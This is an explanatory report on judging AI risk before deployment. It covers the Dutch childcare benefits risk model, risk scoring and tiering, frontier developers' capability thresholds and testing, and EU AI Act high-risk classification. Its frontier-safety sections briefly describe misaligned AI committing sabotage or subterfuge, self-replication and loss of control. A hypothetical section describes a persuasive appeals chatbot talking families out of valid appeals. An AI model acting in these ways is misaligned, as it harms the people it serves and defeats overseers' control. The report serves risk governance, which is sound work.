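# Judging the risk of an AI system before deployment: capabilities, domains and readiness in public and humanitarian work

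## What does an evaluator decide before an AI system is deployed?

Before an organisation deploys an AI system, an evaluator has to judge whether the system could do serious harm and whether it is ready for use. The evaluator may be a person or a body, inside or outside the organisation. They can approve the deployment, ask for more checks and safeguards, or stop it.

Written methods for assessing AI risk are fairly new. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) searched in November 2022 for frameworks in practical use and selected 16 that were concrete enough to study. The oldest dated from 2018, and ten were published or last updated in 2022. Government agencies published nine of the 16.

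Under any framework, an evaluator makes three judgements. One is about the model's capabilities, including those nobody plans to use. AI developers make this judgement when they test a new model against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they must add safeguards or hold the model back.

Another decision concerns the use case, meaning a particular task with its users, its data and the people it affects. The evaluator judges its domain sensitivity, which is how much harm an error or misuse would do because of the field, the setting and the people affected. The EU's AI Act relies on this judgement for its high-risk class, the AI systems that must meet its strictest requirements short of a ban.

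The last is deployment readiness, meaning whether the tests, safeguards, staff and complaint procedures are good enough now for this system in this place. Many projects make this judgment at a decision gate, a set point where a named body must choose whether to proceed, redesign, pause or stop.

Two systems in one town hall show why an evaluator needs to consider capability, domain and readiness. The first is a simple scoring formula, far weaker than any chatbot, that selects benefit claims for suspension. The second is a leading language model that summarises the minutes of internal meetings for the people who attended them. An evaluator who looked only at capability would study the language model and approve the formula without scrutiny, and one who looked only at domain sensitivity would do the opposite. Neither would know which system was ready. The formula might have trained reviewers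 and a working appeals desk behind it, while the summariser might be sending confidential minutes to a company with which the town hall has no contract.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities began using something close to that scoring formula, which they called a risk classification model, to find childcare benefit applications that were likely to contain errors. The benefit covers part of what parents pay for childcare, up to 96 percent for those on low incomes. The authorities pay it in advance and work out the final entitlement afterwards, so a family can end up owing money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses official documents to reconstruct how the model worked.

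The model was based on a comparison of past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It checked each application against several dozen risk factors, gave one or more points for each factor met, and added the points into a risk score. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, and those families' payments stopped at once. The civil servant could label the applicant a fraudster but was not told why the score was high. The model also had a self-learning element, so its workings could change without anyone reprogramming it.

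One factor was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and people without it scored higher. The government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because the score depended partly on whether a person was a Dutch national.

The consequences of a high score depended more on the rules than on the software. The authorities could reclaim everything they had paid if a childcare contract was missing a signature. If a parent with a fraud label owed more than €3,000, officials assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Families fell into debt and some lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

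The official count of people harmed is in the finance ministry's progress report on compensation (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied, and the ministry had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. The average award was about €40,400. The ministry recognised some 14,740 parents only at a second, fuller review, after a first check had found no harm.

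The official count of victims is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The responsible minister rejected this in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the old mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. She also refused to reopen the assessments, so the dispute will probably remain unresolved. Subtracting 20,000 from the official count would still leave more than 23,000 parents. All these figures cover the whole scandal, and nobody has published a count of the families harmed by the model alone. Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important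 part of the affair.

Nobody asked beforehand what a wrong score would do to a family, or which families would get one. Those questions belong in an impact assessment, which is a documented study, made before deployment, of whom a system may affect, how, and what will be done about it. Amnesty found that the tax authorities had not assessed the model's effects on human rights. A technical test would have been a poor substitute, because the model had learned from officials' past decisions and could have matched them well while repeating any unfairness in them.

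Amnesty argues that an assessment would have let the authorities identify and reduce the risks. That may be too hopeful, because four government advisory councils warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, and those responsible still took years to acknowledge the damage. But when those warnings began, the model had already been running for three years. The same warning in 2013 would have reached people who could still have left citizenship out of the score or told reviewers what the score was based on.

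### Risk, and what a score leaves out

In ordinary risk management, risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how severe it would be. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies, has the usual recipe. A team gives each risk a likelihood from 1 (a chance below 5 percent) to 5 (above 80 percent) and an impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and multiplies:

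risk score = likelihood × impact

The result lies between 1 and 25. The team then compares the risk with the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk its leaders have agreed to bear.

Multiplying likelihood by severity is convenient, but it loses information. A near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) and a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) both score 5, though few people would treat them alike. The likelihood rating also depends on whether the team considers harm to a particular person or to anyone. Suppose a system wrongs 2 percent of the people it scores. The chance that it wrongs a particular person falls in the lowest band, a 1. If it scores 40,000 people, it will wrong about 800 of them, so it is almost certain to wrong at least one, which rates a 5. Both ratings are correct, but for the same severity the second makes the risk score five times as high.

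A careful evaluator asks how many people a system reaches and how well those people could cope with a mistake. Xia and colleagues similarly sort the risk factors in their frameworks into hazard (what could do harm), exposure (who could be affected) and vulnerability (how badly it would harm them).

When judging how much harm an error would do, the evaluator also considers who would bear it and whether it could be undone. In the Dutch case, late compensation could not give back a home lost ten years earlier, even though suspending a payment had looked reversible because the state could always pay later. The government aims to complete financial compensation by the end of 2027, fourteen years after the model came into use. By October 2026 it was expected to miss that date, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

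An evaluator also considers whether people can refuse to use the system or be subject to it. A customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can go to another shop, but a Dutch parent could avoid the risk model only by not claiming the benefit, and parents did not know that the model existed. Where people cannot refuse, redress matters more, meaning a way to question a decision, have it corrected and obtain a remedy. The UK toolkit has a separate risk category for redress. Older frameworks covered it less consistently. Of the 11 in the survey by Xia and colleagues that stated their guiding principles, only five included the right to contest a decision.

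The final decision depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards have been applied. The UK government lists four things a team can do about a risk: avoid it, limit it, transfer it to a third party, or accept it because it falls within the organisation's tolerance. Transferring a risk may not protect the people the system affects. If a family's payment is wrongly stopped, a contract can make the supplier liable, but the family still goes without the money.

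To estimate residual risk, an evaluator also has to ask whether each safeguard works. A civil servant reviewed every application that the Dutch model flagged, but could not see why it was flagged and so had little basis for checking the model's judgment. An evaluator who assumed that this review was fully effective would have badly underestimated the residual risk.

### Why scrutiny comes in tiers

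Organisations first run a short screening to place each AI system in a risk tier, one of a few ordered levels, each with its own set of required checks. They do this because a proper assessment takes time from data scientists, lawyers and people who know the service, and a large public body may have dozens of AI tools, some of them features inside software it bought for other reasons. If all of them got the same scrutiny, either the backlog would become unmanageable or every assessment would be shallow.

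AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement AI Risk Assessments*, a guide for organisations adopting AI, suggests screening systems to "triage rather than block". The screening uses indicators such as the system's autonomy, the type of decision and the groups affected, with thresholds above which a system needs more oversight. The guide also suggests screening bought-in tools before signing the contract. Screening early lets a team change a design or choose another supplier while it can still do so at little cost.

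When a system's risk tier determines which checks it gets, a system placed in too low a tier skips the checks that would have exposed the mistake. Officials can make this mistake in good faith because of how a system is labelled. The Dutch tax authorities described their model as monitoring for inaccuracy and as "supervision", not as fraud detection. If a screening form had asked whether the system detected fraud, an official could have ticked "no". A question about what happens to a person with a high score would have made it harder to avoid further checks.

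A system's risk tier can also become outdated. Under the UK toolkit, teams should reassess when circumstances change, for instance after an update to the underlying model. If a system is self-learning, like the Dutch one, the model in use a year later may not be the one the evaluator approved.

### Who makes the judgement

The provider of an AI system is the organisation that develops it or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both evaluate it. The provider knows how it built and tested the model, but it has a product to sell and seldom sees the office where the system is used. The deployer knows that office and the people it serves, but it usually wants the savings that justified the purchase.

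The second kind of interest was a serious problem in the Dutch case. The tax authorities had to show that they seized enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their data-driven methods. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive, because money seized from an innocent family also counted towards the target. The authorities' own programmers had built the model, so the provider and deployer were the same organisation, and no outside body had a binding say on human rights.

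Even well-meaning organisations tend to assess risk internally from their own point of view. The UK toolkit defines a risk as "a potential future event that affects your objectives". Its categories correct for much of this by including fairness, redress and harm to people. Still, an evaluator using this definition could overlook harm like that in the Dutch case, where wrongly reclaiming a benefit did not obviously hinder the authorities' objectives at the time.

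Other evaluators are further removed from the project. An internal reviewer outside the project team has no stake in that project but shares an employer, and often a budget, with the people who do. In the UK arrangement, senior leaders set the risk appetite and the departmental board ideally signs it off, so the reviewer works to a limit others have chosen. An outside auditor is more independent, though the organisation under audit is usually the client and decides what to show. A regulator gains nothing from a launch, but it may have few staff to spare and may act late. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, for example, established in July 2020 that nationality played a part in the model, seven years after the model came into use. The people whom a system scores have the most at stake but, in most arrangements, no part in the evaluation.

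### An invented case: the household-ranking tool

The household-ranking tool is a hypothetical system, simple enough that an evaluator can assess it under very different frameworks and compare the results. A register lists 40,000 displaced households, and there is enough money to help 10,000 of them. A model uses the registration data to rank the households by predicted need. A staff member approves the list, and people can appeal by phone.

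The model needs no remarkable ability, so a capability test would reveal little to worry about. Its use is more worrying. The number of places is fixed, so every household that the model wrongly puts in the top 10,000 pushes out one that should have been there, and a household that refuses to be ranked presumably gets nothing.

The system's readiness depends on two safeguards, the check of the list and the phone line, and the facts given leave both in doubt. At one minute per household, checking 10,000 names would take one person about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. If the list shows only the households selected, the person checking it cannot notice those wrongly left out. The phone line might catch these errors, but only if the households have a phone, know that a ranking took place and call before the money is gone.

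## Which capabilities of a model call for extra scrutiny?

Developers of the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. They must do so without knowing every later use, because the same model may summarise minutes in one office and write software in another. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, which names dangerous abilities in advance and links test results to decisions about development and release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is an industry guide to the tests.

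Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks for deciding which capabilities call for extra scrutiny. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that regulators and companies agree on two pressing dangers: AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks, and AI that helps them build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some companies also plan for loss of control, where a system acts against the intent of its designers or users. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, has a category for systems that replicate and adapt on their own.

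### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has four capability thresholds. A system is "misaligned" here if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Area | Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with a serious potential for catastrophe | Filter dangerous requests and answers, vet users who need exemptions, pay outsiders to find ways round the safeguards, tighten security |
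| New chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the system, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it has enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible | Publish regular reports on its abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
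| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Log and analyse all critical development work, test the model's goals and behaviour, fund ambitious security research, obtain an outside review |

The wording leaves a lot to judgement. For known weapons, the test is whether a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", but "significantly" has no numerical definition. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The table also has no row for cyberattacks, although Caputo and colleagues list them among the agreed dangers.

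The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with other harms elsewhere, including in its usage policy.

### How testers look for a dangerous ability

In the simplest test, testers give a model tasks related to the danger and count how many it completes. A good score shows that the model has relevant skills, but not how much it would help a person who lacks them. To measure that, testers can run what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation. They ask novices to carry out the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and compare success rates. If 6 of 40 novices succeeded without the model and 14 of 40 with it, the model would have raised the success rate from 15 to 35 percent.

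That result depends on what the unaided group may use. Caputo and colleagues give a simple internet search as one possible baseline. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is sensible because if a developer compared each model only with the one before it, a long series of small increases could look harmless at every step.

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because the testers may have worded the task badly or given the model too few attempts. Drawing out everything a model can do is called elicitation, and it can greatly change a test's result. For example, if a model succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

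Developers have sometimes tested less thoroughly than this. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had not used this best-of-several method or had not asked the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026, web page last updated in May). It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's capabilities, but it changed its policy to require testers to put in as much effort as they would expect from an attacker.

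A capability test can only show that a model can do at least a certain amount. But to justify a release, a developer needs a convincing reason to think that the model's capabilities don't exceed some limit. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes this point about Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all defend their releases partly by pointing to upper limits on risk.

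### A close call: Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level AI research, a threshold named AI R&D-4. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

Anthropic had earlier stopped relying on a fixed list of tests for such decisions because it could miss new dangers. Instead, its evaluators had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, using the best evidence available at the time.

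Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had given the same warning in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the developer's documents describing each model and its tests. It therefore did not base the decision on those assessments alone, and also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

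This was a reasonable way to handle an unclear result, because the model got extra scrutiny even though nobody had shown that it needed it. The promise also came before the result, which made the work harder to skip. Still, the "no" on AI R&D-4 depended on the judgement of the company that wanted to sell the model.

For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a statistical index of capability, which the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe. The index combines many benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks, into one score per model, even if no model has taken all of them. It uses item response theory, a method that places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In a common form of the theory, the chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability θ and a task's difficulty b:

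chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The formula also shows why easy tests stop being useful. Suppose one model is a point more able than another. On tasks whose difficulty equals the weaker model's ability, the weaker model succeeds 50 percent of the time and the stronger one 73 percent. On tasks five points easier, the rates are 99.3 and 99.8 percent, a difference that a few badly worded questions could hide. A developer then needs harder tests, which take time to write. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

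Anthropic's current threshold for automated research partly avoids the problem because it is based on the speed of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so models gain by a factor of nine. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 81. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend would probably speed up further.

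A July 2026 clarification excludes from the threshold cases where AI does a great deal of the research but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic excludes them because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The drawback is that a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without reaching the threshold.

Outsiders can check such judgements only in part. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a ministry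 that relies on the published version has to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

A capability threshold matters only if crossing it changes what a developer does. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that unilateral promise in version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February.

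Anthropic's main reason was competition. The overall danger depends on every developer, so if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. The company that stopped would also lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

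The argument is persuasive, but any developer can make it. If each company waits for the others to stop, none will, even if all would prefer a general pause. Caputo and colleagues had warned in 2025 that companies might neglect risk management where it made them less competitive, and that the pressure to do so would be strongest for the most capable models, which also pose the most risk.

Anthropic kept two conditional commitments to delay, both for models that cross its threshold for automated research. One applies when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless rival, where a promise to delay would be hardest to keep and might matter most. In that case, Anthropic says it would "strongly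 consider" pausing.

Some checks limit that discretion. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because other companies pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. For ordinary risk reports, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

### Training compute as a legal shortcut

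According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A law also has to identify the models it covers, preferably before testing is finished. One way to do this is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training and count it afterwards, and for years more compute was a good sign of a more capable model.

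In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early that year that lawmakers were relying too heavily on that link. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies were increasingly improving their models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. That extra reasoning happens when people use the model, so it adds nothing to the training total.

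Anthropic supplied stronger evidence in December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, but McCandlish said that a law relying on that number alone could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

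The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10²⁶. If so, the threshold would still cover the largest models but would miss some slightly smaller ones that may be capable enough to worry about.

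Lowering the compute threshold helps, but perhaps not for long. In Anthropic's example, algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute after about two years and one month. Models just under the new threshold would then be roughly as capable as models just under the old one are now. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though outsiders cannot check the comparison because rivals keep their figures secret.

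Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it to agree on limits to how fast they advance. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A limit based on loss would therefore leave out part of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

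Evaluators can reasonably use compute to decide which models to examine first, but falling below a compute threshold is a poor reason to stop examining a model.

### Why one assessment is not enough

Caputo and colleagues proposed a procedure that gives compute this more modest role. Their memo draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They argue that developers should place a model in a risk tier before pretraining and reconsider the tier at each later stage.

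The first placement is a forecast based on the planned compute, the data and the model's design. If the forecast is that the model will be dangerous, the developer should protect it against theft from the first day of training, because thieves could take it before anyone has tested it. During pretraining, the developer tests intermediate versions to see whether the forecast still holds. It tests the model again after pretraining and after post-training, the stage in which the developer adds skills and teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

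Models need scrutiny after release too, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous if someone finds a new way around its safeguards or a skilled criminal group emerges. Users can also connect an old model to new tools and get more out of it than the original testers did. Caputo and colleagues want developers and regulators to reassess models after changes like these, and suggest grouping similar older models so that testers can examine one representative from each group.

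The tiers should reflect expected harm where people can estimate it, for example as the probability of a given number of deaths. According to the memo, this could work for cyberattacks, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them. For loss of control, where the uncertainties are much larger, the memo proposes using detailed scenarios, or capability tests where even those scenarios fail.

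They would also add a safety buffer, wider where the possible harm is worse, so that a model near a boundary goes into the higher tier. The right size for a buffer is hard to determine. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between a tested model and a danger threshold, but in one domain its tests were not designed to establish that margin. The company dropped the number in 2024 because its methods could not predict the right buffer with confidence. If nobody can calculate the buffer, setting it is another matter of judgement, but leaning towards the higher tier is still better than treating a borderline result as a pass.

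### What a ministry or aid agency should look for

The household-ranking tool would meet none of these thresholds. People may rely on it heavily, but it cannot help with weapons, do AI research or engage in subterfuge. It also takes far too little compute to train. If each of the 40,000 records has 50 fields and training takes a million operations per field, the total is 2 × 10¹² operations, and the threshold of 10²⁶ is fifty trillion times higher.

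None of this shows that the ranking is fair or accurate. A developer sets thresholds to catch models whose dangerous abilities are too strong. A deployer also has to ask whether a system's ordinary abilities are strong enough for its work, and what it could do with the access it gets.

The ability to act without approval is important for a deployer to check. If the agency replaced the household-ranking tool with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, and let it send the payments without a staff member's approval, a mistake could reach thousands of families before anyone saw it. High test scores would give little assurance against this. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that leading models excel in difficult fields yet still fail at some kinds of counting and at recovering from errors in longer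 tasks. An agent that writes excellent software might therefore still miscount the children in a household.

Access to tools and records can matter more than the model itself. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define frontier AI by its capabilities, with no compute threshold, and point out that its boundary also shifts with tools, permissions and operating environments. A model that the agency allowed to read the register could leak a family's location. If it could also edit the register, it could change the record staff would consult if the family appealed. Neither change in access requires a more capable model, and an administrator could make either in a few minutes. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings also takes access into account, and the company expects that the threshold may one day apply to systems inside governments.

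Persuasion becomes a concern when a system talks to the people it affects. Suppose the agency put a chatbot on the appeals line. A persuasive one could talk families out of valid appeals, perhaps only by sounding certain that the ranking was right. Fewer families would appeal, and a manager could easily conclude from this that the ranking had improved.

With local languages, the danger is usually that the model has too little ability. Suppose the chatbot takes one call from each of 40,000 households. It misunderstands 25 percent of calls from the 4,000 households that speak a minority language and 2 percent of the rest. The overall error rate would be 4.3 percent, which might look acceptable. The agency would find the problem only by testing each language separately, with people who speak it.

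### Joining capability triggers to the sector

Xavier has proposed a framework for public bodies that combines what a model can do with where they use it. Public bodies monitor abilities such as tool use, reliability in a particular field and how long a system can work alone. Separately, they classify each use case by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether people can reverse an error. Critical sectors include justice, health, taxation and benefits administration.

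The institution then sets "if-then" triggers in advance, so that stricter controls follow automatically if a certain ability, pattern of incidents or sign of misuse appears. These controls might include tighter access, an independent review, more human oversight or suspension of the system. Staff review the arrangements at fixed intervals, such as every three or six months, and look at near misses and model updates as well as actual harm.

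Under this framework the household-ranking tool would probably get close scrutiny, even though it passes the developers' tests. The main risk is malfunction. Its closest match among the listed sectors is benefits administration, and an error is hard to reverse once the money has gone to someone else. If an update let the model change records or approve its own list, a capability trigger might require the agency to switch off that function until an independent reviewer had examined it. The agency would also need a trigger based on incidents, because the present tool could do serious damage without gaining any new ability. It could suspend the ranking if, say, more than one in ten appeals succeeded.

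Writing triggers in advance makes a warning sign harder to explain away, because people have already agreed what it would mean. Anthropic's promise of a sabotage report has the same advantage. But Xavier built the framework from existing reports and research and has not tested it. The framework also has no rule for combining the risk type, the sector and reversibility into a tier, so two careful evaluators could put the same system in different tiers.

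Someone also has to notice when a trigger has been met. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Because the people with these responsibilities work for the provider, an agency that builds on the provider's model needs its own person to monitor permissions and appeals, and a contract that requires the provider to announce changes to the model.

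Many governments are not yet ready to apply this scrutiny. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment, and fewer than 30 percent had them for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

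## How does EU law decide that a use of AI is high-risk?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use, so a simple model can face stricter rules than a far more powerful one. General-purpose models also have separate rules that depend on capability. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems come next and are legal, but their providers and deployers must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. The last two levels cover systems with limited risk and systems with little or no risk.

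Article 6 of the EU AI Act contains the test for high-risk status. An evaluator first checks that the software counts as an AI system. The system is then high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, or if its purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas. A system on the list can still qualify for an exception, unless it profiles people.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain, with many examples, how the Commission reads Article 6. The Commission published them on 19 May, but they had been due by 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to follow them.

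In July, the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described the guidelines as a draft, open for consultation until 23 July. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. There was no sign of a final version by early December, so some of the examples below may change.

### Is it an AI system, and is it part of a regulated product?

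Under the Act, an AI system is machine-based, has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission points out that some automated decision-making falls outside this definition. The Dutch tax authorities' risk model would probably have met the definition, because it was derived from past applications and had a self-learning element. If officials had chosen every factor and set its points by hand, the model might have fallen outside the Act, even if it had flagged the same families.

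A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI tool calculates how often travellers on each route overstay, and an ordinary rules engine applies those rates to named people. The combination is high-risk, although neither part would be on its own.

An AI system can be high-risk, first, under product safety law. The system must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. AI used in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case.

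An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), clarified the definition of a safety component. A component used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Ministries and aid agencies will probably encounter this route mostly in medical equipment. Their other systems are more likely to fall under Annex III.

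### The eight areas

Annex III names eight areas, with a short list of high-risk uses in each.

| Area | Some of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, inferring sensitive characteristics, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic and for supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, detecting cheating |
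| Employment | Recruiting and managing workers |
| Essential private and public services | Deciding on public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, handling emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing whether someone may reoffend, evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Assessing the risk a traveller poses, helping officials examine asylum and visa applications |
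| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judicial authorities, influencing elections |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose is one of the listed uses. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A school's timetabling software, for example, is used in education, but timetabling is not on the list of education uses.

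A system stays on the list even if a person approves each decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The rule is sensible, given how little human review did for the Dutch families.

### Public benefits

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Benefits are essential if people need them to take a full part in society or to improve their standard of living. The European Commission lists unemployment and sickness benefits, healthcare, social housing and childcare, among others. It leaves out tax remission because that is not a benefit as such, although losing it hurts a family's budget as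 much as losing a benefit of the same value.

Using AI to rank people for scarce help also counts as high-risk, even if all of them are eligible. One of the Commission's examples is a system that helps a local authority divide limited home-care hours among people who already qualify. Without this example, a provider could have argued that its system only decided the order of a queue.

The Commission also treats a system as high-risk if it flags benefit claims for further investigation, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. The Dutch model did almost exactly this. The tax authorities described it as "supervision", but that description would not have kept it out of the high-risk category.

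By contrast, a system that identifies people who may need preventive care is outside point 5(a), as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude people. A deployer could easily break that condition accidentally. If the system finds 500 people and the clinic has 200 appointments, a busy manager may well start at the top of the list.

### Migration and asylum

The migration list covers four uses: lie detectors and similar tools; assessments of the risk a person poses; help with examining applications for asylum, visas or residence; and tools that detect or identify people.

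For risk assessments, the European Commission mainly considers whether the output is about an identifiable person. A system that ranks visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay is high-risk, but one that forecasts how many people will arrive next month is not, as long as nobody can be identified from the results. A system that produces a general overstay rate becomes high-risk if border guards apply that rate to a named traveller.

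Focusing on individuals gives people a decision they can challenge, but it misses some harm to groups. For example, a government might use a forecast to decide which border crossing to close, and thousands of people could lose their route to safety even though no system had scored any of them.

Some systems in this area may be illegal. Giving each migrant a general trustworthiness score, based on their behaviour and personal data over time, may amount to banned social scoring. Even a system that meets every high-risk requirement must comply with asylum law, including the rule against sending refugees back to danger.

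How a rescue tool is classified depends on what its provider intends it for. The Commission places a system meant only for search and rescue outside the list of high-risk migration uses. The same system falls under the list's border-control uses if its provider also intends it for border control and it meets the other conditions. An agency that buys a drone system to find boats in distress should therefore check what else the provider says it is for.

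### Emergency services

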